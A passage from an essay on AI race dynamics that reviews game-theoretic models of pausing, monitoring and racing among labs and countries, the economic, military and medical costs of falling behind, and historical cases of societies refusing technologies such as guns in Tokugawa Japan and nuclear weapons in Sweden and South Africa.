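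*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to pause, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly continues from the start, it needs 12 months to draw level, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gets fewer of these as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to notice and restart. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after 12 months needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.7. An inspection system that was fast enough at the start of the pause can therefore become too slow later, even if it still works just as well.

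In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If monitoring exposes a breakout in time with probability p, cheating is worth p + 3.2(1 − p), which falls below 2.5 once p reaches 32%. Poor inspections can therefore be enough to deter cheating, though at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

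As the time to respond shrinks, keeping p at 32% takes more intensive monitoring, until its cost exceeds what the countries gain from the agreement. In the example, this happens almost 19 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement altogether. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years.

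Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are no more reliable than those choices. The dates also depend on the assumption that being behind, even temporarily, is a decisive loss. In the same calibration, a leader that paused for a full 36 months while its rival cheated would lose its lead for a time but still reach the final level of capability first.

### Waiting for the other side to stop

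A firm that has stopped may also have trouble proving it. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Racing to Ruin* by having each firm learn of its rival's stop after a random delay. In one example, a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone against a rival that never finds out is worth 0.74. Stopping together is so much better that a firm will risk stopping first even when its rival is slow to notice. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 of the model's time units.

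With shorter delays the race always ends, but each firm wants to stop second. If the delays are short enough, the firms overshoot the point where they would otherwise have stopped by an average amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm when the firms doubt each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped is longer than about 2.3 units, the firms can stop together at an agreed moment, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting is safe enough to be tempting. Each firm then waits for the other to stop first, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If the delay is below 0.56 units, a firm can safely stop first, because a willing rival will follow soon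 enough.

A shorter lag never hurts in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but the firms in that model are sure of each other's motives and can resume racing if the other cheats. Two governments that have each called the other reckless seem closer to the players in *Racing to Ruin*, who doubt each other's motives. Partial improvements in monitoring may not be enough for such governments unless they have some other reason to believe the rival is willing to stop.

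### More rivals, and less certainty

Both papers focus on two firms, but the AI race has more. *Racing to Ruin* extends one result to any number of firms. If every firm sees every stop immediately, none continues past the point where the last remaining firm would choose to stop. The models in which news of a stop is slow or uncertain have no such extension.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among many firms, each of which divides its resources once between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would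 hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

This differs from the high-hazard range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms give up racing because it is too dangerous. The leader there controls the danger while it is ahead, so its restraint makes everyone safer, at least for a while. When many firms are racing, one can leave without making the race much safer. Because the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* choose only once, none of them can threaten to resume racing if the others don't slow down.

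Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues nevertheless find that one firm can sometimes slow the others by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach. In Fudenberg and Koh's 0.9 case, the leader gains nothing from slowing alone because its rival races regardless. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how rivals respond.

In Gan's model of N labs that start out equal, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down too if the prize for winning is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps without it. This condition always holds with two labs, but it becomes harder to meet as the number of labs grows. The prize must be worth more than three times that value with three labs, eight times with four and 15 times with five. If it is worth less, the others speed up.

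Adding labs also speeds up Gan's race. Two labs get through the dangerous period in about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four or five labs, it takes less than 15 months and the chance rises to 81%.

Rivals may also hold back for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay deploying AI to learn from their rivals' experiments. This could look like restraint from the outside, but it doesn't guarantee that a firm will keep holding back once it has learned enough.

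A more serious problem is that Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms know the hazard. In their example, the level at which pacing becomes possible and the level at which racing stops being an equilibrium differ by only a factor of two, and real estimates of AI risk vary by much more. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second values racing forever at 1/2.4, or about 0.42, and pacing at 0.4, so it races. The first then races too, as with the unconvinced government in the earlier tables.

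In the model, the safety threshold also rises by itself, at no cost to anyone and at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. With a constant hazard and g = 0.8, the dividing lines fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With g = 0.05, they rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and a hazard of 0.9 no longer supports pacing. A pause could therefore become harder to sustain if safety research stalled during it.

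In Gan's model, safety comes mostly from research that needs time and computing power. If the labs learned nothing from that research, slowing down would only expose them to the danger for longer, and even a rule binding every lab would not slow them. Progress on safety can also encourage labs to move faster. Raising every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but raises the labs' spending on capability research from 50% to 75%.

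In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs each firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the losses to society. A government that expected a catastrophe to fall mainly on its rival would have less reason to pace than the model implies, while people outside the race would have more reason to want pacing. At a constant hazard of 0.4, a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster eventually. Both firms in the example still prefer it to pacing because of the profits they would make first, but people outside the race get no share of those profits.

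## What falling behind costs

The models of racing reduce defeat to a single number, such as B for Abraham and colleagues or 1 − W for Roussel and colleagues. In practice, a country that fell behind could lose in four ways. Its income could be lower than it would otherwise have been, its military could become too weak to defend it, it could come to depend on foreign suppliers, and its people could wait longer for benefits such as medical treatments. A country could suffer some of these losses without the others. For example, a rich country that buys all its AI abroad might lose little income but still depend on its suppliers.

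### Lower income

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows 3% a year while the other grows 10%. After 20 years, the slower economy is 1.8 times its original size and the faster one is 6.7 times, so the slower one produces about 21% of their combined output. Its people are richer than before, but the faster-growing one can outbid it for scarce goods and outspend it on weapons.

The gap doesn't close when the fast growth ends. If both economies then grow at 3%, the slower one keeps its 21% share indefinitely. To draw level, it would need 20 years of 10% growth while the other grew at 3%. Even if the slower economy had switched to 10% growth after only five years, its share would stay at 42% for as long as both kept growing at that rate.

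The size of the gap depends on how much growth AI adds, and economists disagree widely about that. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030. If one economy grew half a point faster than the other for 20 years, the slower one would end up with almost 48% of their joint output. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek) finds that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines.

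The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) likens AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) by Latham-Proença, a grantmaker who works on growth in poor countries. The paper models how AI could repeat this divergence. In the model, machines take over a rising share of economic tasks, and growth rises with that share. Poor countries follow the same path some years later, partly because low wages make automation less worthwhile. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but loses $48,000 if it replaces one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe.

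If machines cost ten times as much relative to workers in one country as in the leading economies, and their cost halves every three years, that country automates about ten years later. In the central scenario, the leading economies automate fully over 15 years and their growth rises to 18% a year, while other countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average incomes in the developing world are about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag.

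Poor countries could close this gap quickly if growth afterward came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, but the gap could last for decades or permanently if growth came from expensive machines. Latham-Proença assumes that every country eventually automates as fully as the leaders, and concedes that this is probably too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, and that the few that caught up began with low-wage manufacturing, which AI may automate. But if robots remain poor at physical work, developing countries could specialize in it, which would make the argument much weaker.

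The lag in this model is the delay in using AI, not in building it. A state that doesn't build AI but lets its firms buy it freely might be only months behind. If it also refuses to use AI, its own fast growth has no start date, and a community that opts out can lose its share of wealth in the same way.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

When countries grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output don't change. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that AGI could change this. An economy could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size.

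If an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, a modest lead could become overwhelming without a war. For example, suppose one economy has 60% of world output and initially grows at 3% a year, while another has 40% and grows at 2%. The leader's share rises to 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. Four months later, the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it must fail at some point before then.

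But countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, so the United States, which has about a quarter of world output, would need more than half to outgrow all the others if they traded with each other. Davidson considers it plausible that the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

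No country can make everything it needs. To produce advanced chips without foreign suppliers, for example, a country would have to rediscover what the Dutch equipment maker ASML knows. Davidson thinks a country might accept the temporary loss from cutting off trade in return for lasting dominance, or soften the loss by reducing trade gradually.

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader fairly convincing. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the most likely version, the United States and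 its allies form a bloc and use tighter chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that copying may become much harder once AIs do the research. No human employees would know the important secrets, so rivals couldn't get them through leaks or by planting a human spy. Even a small country with a sufficient head start could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This assumes that the country keeps control of AIs whose work no human fully understands.

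In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) project a much less dramatic outcome than Davidson does. Even if capital's share of income grows ten times faster than it has recently, they expect the United States to produce 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China 16.9%. They call this American hegemony, but 25.3% is about the share the United States has now. Davidson's result requires growth to keep accelerating, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect this even after AGI.

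### Military weakness and decisive advantage

A country could also lose its independence long before it lost most of its share of world output. The argument that the winner of an AI race gains a decisive strategic advantage goes roughly as follows. AGI could do most or all human work, and large numbers of AGI systems could speed up science, industry and government decisions. This would give the winner economic and technological superiority, which would lead to military superiority. If AI also took over AI research, each generation would quickly build a better one, and a lead of a few months could grow too large for anyone to close. The winner could then stop the loser from ever catching up.

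Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics is advancing too slowly for a lead in software to produce them quickly.

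Rivals can also stop a lead from growing. In 2025, AI companies were generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five can keep out the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the companies would need far more than a few months to reach level five, so a rival could steal a leading model and keep up. A rival that feared subjugation could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might produce a larger lead, but it would also raise the risk that humans lose control, and then no country would have the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider any of these points conclusive, since AI could also improve the leader's defenses.

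They revise the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because victory may bring less power. Mutual restraint stays at 3, so a state no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a state with any doubt about its rival does better to race. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore also depends on their other claims, that racing provokes rivals to race and that cooperation or deterrence can restrain them.

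Their case is also more reassuring for close rivals than for states that abstain. They find it plausible that very advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI. A small state that has never built a frontier model may lack the expertise to use a stolen one, and it probably can't threaten a superpower's data centers, although several such states acting together might have more influence. Its weakness would be temporary if the technology spread or the leading powers kept one another in check, but permanent if one of them got far enough ahead to prevent both.

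### What a country gains by dropping safety rules

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would leave a country militarily weaker. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls giving up regulation for this reason the "Regulation Sacrifice" and examines three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained through deregulation would last, that safety rules slow developers significantly, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

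On the first assumption, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. That comparison ends at a time when followers were especially close to the leaders. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares downloadable models with the best closed ones, finds that the gap between them was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

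Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is mixed. Companies in a British program for testing financial products under supervision got approval 40% faster than usual, and the median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that approval can be quick under good rules, but they come from other industries. Abiri also reports that China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. The delay undermines the idea that China doesn't regulate AI, but it is about as long as America's lead by David Sacks's estimate.

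Abiri concludes that deregulation makes countries less secure over every period considered. In the near term, it removes safeguards against cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, it weakens the screening of DNA orders and the model testing that make biological weapons harder to build. In the long term, it leaves governments with fewer ways to control AGI. Since AI spreads quickly, adversaries also get dangerous capabilities within months. Abiri accepts that giving up some security might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, so this argument too depends on how long a lead lasts and what the leading country can do with it.

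### How quickly followers catch up

Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. On its capabilities index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag for open models at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

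The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi-K3 in July 2026. On Moonshot's own selection of 35 benchmarks, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, as scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But both scored 51 on an index where the best closed model already scored 60. If AI progress speeds up, a follower that stays four months behind will fall further behind in ability.

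Followers keep up cheaply in part through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They pay for the outputs and skip much of the work of learning how to produce them. Davidson notes that any company selling access to its AI makes distillation possible, and that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of its performance, helped others reproduce the model's method. Abiri reports that DeepSeek spent $6 million on the training run for a comparable model, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, although DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher.

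People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In November 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

Leaders can also restrict the computing power that followers use. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in overseas data centers. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Earlier restrictions had a smaller effect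 than their supporters hoped, partly because they pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. It is too early to tell whether the new rule will have a larger effect.

Followers have so far received most of the benefits of frontier AI within months and at low cost, but they depend heavily on leaders continuing to sell access, publish methods and allow the sale of chips. A country that stopped receiving new models could keep using the ones it had already downloaded, but it would fall further behind over time. A state that abstains from developing AI is even more dependent, because it relies on others to catch up with the leaders. If American rules slow Moonshot down, they also slow the supply of free models to countries with no AI developers of their own.

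Dependence can be expensive even if the supply continues. In Davidson's German example, German manufacturers might keep most of the gains if American AI companies compete, but a single company could charge monopoly prices and take most of them. A country can escape this dependence if it can switch suppliers or run a good enough open-weight model on its own computers. Dependence is likely to last if the country loses the engineers and industries it would need to replace a supplier, or if one government controls all the chips.

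### The cost of delay to people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might find treatments that would save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If a safe superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability x that it kills everyone, launching it immediately would give a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

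The result changes if people can wait for AI to become safer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe at the start and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The best time to wait is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these waiting times, counted from the moment a launch becomes possible:

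| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people die while waiting and get little in return, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens the wait. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years. Bostrom also considers that few people would accept an even chance of doubling their remaining life or dying at once, which favors waiting somewhat longer.

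Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system. He therefore favors moving quickly to AGI and pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that restraint has to start before AI crosses the danger threshold. Bostrom's schedule works only if developers can contain a finished AGI while they study it and if competition allows them to pause at that stage.

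In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach because it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and assumes that people would accept a large chance of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk on those terms, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

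A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper in support of acceleration even though its calculation ignores most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people is one part of a plausible ethical view and is worth analyzing separately. The paper also says its models don't justify any particular policy.

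The 97% figure shows why an average can be a poor guide. At that risk, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42 only because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years outweighs a 97% chance that everyone dies at once. The argument against long delays is much stronger when the risk is already low, because many people would die during the wait and it would prevent few deaths. Old and sick people would lose the most from a delay, because they are less likely than young and healthy people to live until a safer system arrives.

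Bostrom's calculation is about when the whole world gets superintelligence. A single state that abstains doesn't delay it for anyone else, and its own loss depends on how soon foreign treatments reach its hospitals. Suppose a country has 1% of the world's deaths, or about 1,700 a day, and a new treatment would prevent a tenth of them. Getting the treatment a year late would mean about 62,000 more deaths, even if its hospitals later caught up completely.

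## Technologies that societies have refused

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that societies don't adopt every useful technology as fast as they can. Grace was replying to people who feared AI but dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme. The essay lists technologies that probably have great economic value but that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, fracking and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

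Even small obstacles can delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people think, and that societies can sometimes refuse a technology without a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because almost nobody would gain from it. If people understood that a certain kind of AI would probably destroy its owners, they would have just as little reason to build it.

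AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up out of concern for harms that wouldn't fall on them. In one case, geoengineering to cool the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented research. In another, researchers might have had covid vaccines more than a month sooner if they had deliberately infected volunteers to test them.

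AI Impacts' main reason for doubt is that it's unclear who would have captured these gains. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no single company or country may have been strongly tempted.

### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks competition leaves societies much less choice. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he cited the saying that technology merely opens a door, and replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. A technology can spread this way even if nobody likes the result. Farming, for example, spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy.

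Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments face a similar pressure, because leaders who fear attack or coercion by other countries are more willing to pass policies that speed up the adoption of technology.

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this view, which they call technological determinism. When they study how an invention came about, they find people with competing ideas making decisions. They also worry that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from trying to change anything. Dafoe replies that their methods suit a smaller question. They can show that the bicycle could have looked different, but not why transport has become faster and buildings taller over the centuries. Dafoe does think individuals can matter a great deal at critical moments, and gave this as a reason for advising DeepMind's leaders.

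Grace and Dafoe could both be right, since a society can refuse a technology for decades and still lose out to one that adopts it. Anyone who wants to stay out of an AI race needs to know how long a refusal can last when somebody else might gain from breaking it.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

*Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Dartmouth English professor Noel Perrin, made Japan's rejection of firearms famous. In Perrin's account, as summarized in *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), Portuguese sailors brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and by 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunmen. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, hated a weapon that let a briefly trained peasant kill an expert swordsman. From 1603, the ruling class made gun-making a government monopoly and permitted very little production. The gun fell out of use until Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Perrin thought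 this proved that people can control technology and, in a passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes, offered it as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

Historians of Japan have shown that much of this is wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the warriors owned only 200. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. The authorities cared more about who carried swords, which marked rank. Although guns were common, people rarely used them to fight, because lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other.

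*Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation throughout the period. Gunsmiths in Sakai, a major center of production, made 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after the supposed abandonment began. The samurai accepted guns too, and turned marksmanship into a respectable martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls.

Japan largely stopped improving its guns. Flintlocks, more modern than Japanese matchlocks, reached the country by 1643 but never spread. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government of the time, controlled who could make and buy weapons. It even paid gunsmiths in one town whether or not they made any guns, so that they wouldn't look for unauthorized customers. But the main reason was that Japan had nobody left to fight. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, quotes the historian Conrad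 Totman: "Guns went out of style because war ended." The shogunate had defeated its last major domestic enemies by 1638 and kept foreigners at a distance.

The corrected history fits Dafoe's account better than Perrin's. A government that had ended competition at home could let a weapon stagnate, but this became dangerous once a stronger competitor arrived from abroad. The shogunate then had to let regional lords rearm, including some old enemies, and it fell within 15 years of Perry's arrival. Still, more than 200 years passed between the end of the civil wars and Perry's arrival, which is much longer than any AI moratorium under discussion.

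### Sweden and South Africa give up the bomb

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) reports that by 1968 its program could have produced them within a few years. Sweden gave up the option because public opposition was growing, the weapons plans conflicted with civilian nuclear power, the United States was pressing it to stop, and international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons were getting stronger. On August 19, 1968, it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

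Wennstrom, writing in *The Spectator*, adds that the issue threatened to split the governing Social Democrats, that the military worried about the cost, and that the United States promised to protect Sweden with its own nuclear weapons. Bergenäs is more cautious, attributing the idea of a deal to some analysts. Bergenäs also describes a problem that would apply to AI. The government banned work on building nuclear weapons but allowed research on defending against them, and because the two overlap, it's hard to say when the weapons program really ended.

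The decision has lasted, although the treaty lets a state withdraw if its supreme interests are in danger. When rumors spread in 2025 that Sweden might restart the program, the country's military chief said there was "no plan to restart that right now" (Allen, 2025, *Sweden’s Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). By then Sweden had joined NATO, whose members include three nuclear powers.

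South Africa gave up nuclear weapons it had already built. According to Gulf News' *South Africa*, it decided in 1974 to build a few bombs, when Soviet influence in the region was growing and it couldn't rely on outside help if attacked. In a crisis, it planned to tell a power such as the United States about them in confidence. By 1989 it had six. President F. W. de Klerk decided that year to change course because the Cold War was ending and 50,000 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. In February 1990 he ordered the bombs destroyed, but he kept them secret from the public until March 1993.

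De Klerk denied that he gave up South Africa's nuclear weapons to keep them from a future Black-led government. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* doubts that the security services felt the same way, and the Mail & Guardian argues that his government weighed domestic political risks and benefits.

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and placed its nuclear plants and enriched uranium under international safeguards, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). It later took a leading role in creating Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone. But officials had destroyed the weapons program's records, which made South Africa's claims harder to check. According to South African History Online, inspectors used thousands of pages of other documents to reconstruct how much bomb material the country had made, and did not confirm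 until August 1994 that the program had been dismantled.

Neither country passed up a clear advantage for the sake of others. South Africa no longer faced the threat its bombs were meant to deter, and Sweden had reason to think it would be about as safe without its own. Sweden is the harder case for Dafoe, because the nuclear-armed Soviet Union lay just across the Baltic Sea. Protection by another nuclear power could explain why competition didn't force Sweden to build a bomb, but then Sweden's refusal depended on another country having one.

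### A weapons ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It allows work on germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, and it has never had inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug organization. Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, and the program employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat.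 Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

AI Impacts cites this as the best example of a government doing in secret what it knows people will condemn. The cheating also grew out of distrust. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that until he visited American sites in 1991, he had believed the United States was running a secret program too. In a trust dilemma, believing that the other side is cheating is enough to make a state cheat.

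The United States kept its promise for those two decades, unaware that its rival was breaking the same promise on a huge scale. It lost little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its military doubted that biological weapons were much use in battle. If AI can give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a state that kept a similar promise about AI while its rival secretly broke it would be in far greater danger.

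### Human cloning and edited embryos

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, which made human cloning seem possible. Dozens of countries banned it, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Gene editing has gone further than cloning. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

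Grace finds human genetic modification notable because it could make countries more competitive, yet they barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. China punished a scientist who might have given it a lead.

But any competitive gain would be slow and uncertain. An edited child takes about 20 years to join the workforce, and scientists still know little about how to improve complex traits such as intelligence safely. A government can therefore ban the practice without worrying about what its neighbors will do next year. Stigma also works well because the necessary experts depend on hospitals, licenses and scientific journals. The stigma may not last, as American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to research embryo editing.

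### Nuclear power

Nuclear power was already in commercial use when opposition to it grew. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates resistance in the United States to 1964, when a company canceled a plant planned for Bodega Bay, California. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany decided to close its plants.

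Safety oversight made new American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, by AI Impacts' estimate, although regulators never banned them. At first, each doubling of total capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as usually happens with new technologies. From about 1970, regulation and protest led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer new designs, so they learned less about building cheaply and safely. Regulators had little reason to loosen the rules, because the public would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for cheap power.

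Some countries lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by refusing nuclear power. They could bear these losses because they had other sources of electricity and no rival could conquer them by building reactors. Their choices also didn't bind other countries. France, which borders both Italy and Germany, went on building nuclear plants.

### What made refusal last

The ratings in this table are rough judgments about each case while the refusal lasted.

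| Case | Advantage given up | Visibility of cheating | Rival present | Outside guarantee | Moral stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better guns, Japan | Small until 1853 | Medium | No, until 1853 | None | Weak |
| Nuclear weapons, Sweden | Uncertain | Medium | Yes | Likely | Growing |
| Nuclear weapons, South Africa | Small by 1990 | High once inspectors arrived | Fading | None | Strong |
| Biological weapons, United States | Small | Low | Yes | Not needed | Strong |
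| Cloning and gene editing | Small and slow | Medium | Weak | Not needed | Strong |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | High | Commercial only | Not needed | Varied by country |

Whether a society can keep refusing a technology seems to depend most on the size of the advantage it gives up. In every case of lasting refusal, the society either gave up little that a rival could use against it or probably had a protector. Moral stigma kept scientists away from cloning, but it didn't stop the Soviet government from making weapons in secret. Visibility mattered most when a state had to convince others that it had disarmed.

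But six cases can't settle the question, and they're well known largely because somebody did refuse. A fair test would also count the societies that tried to refuse a technology and gave in or disappeared.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

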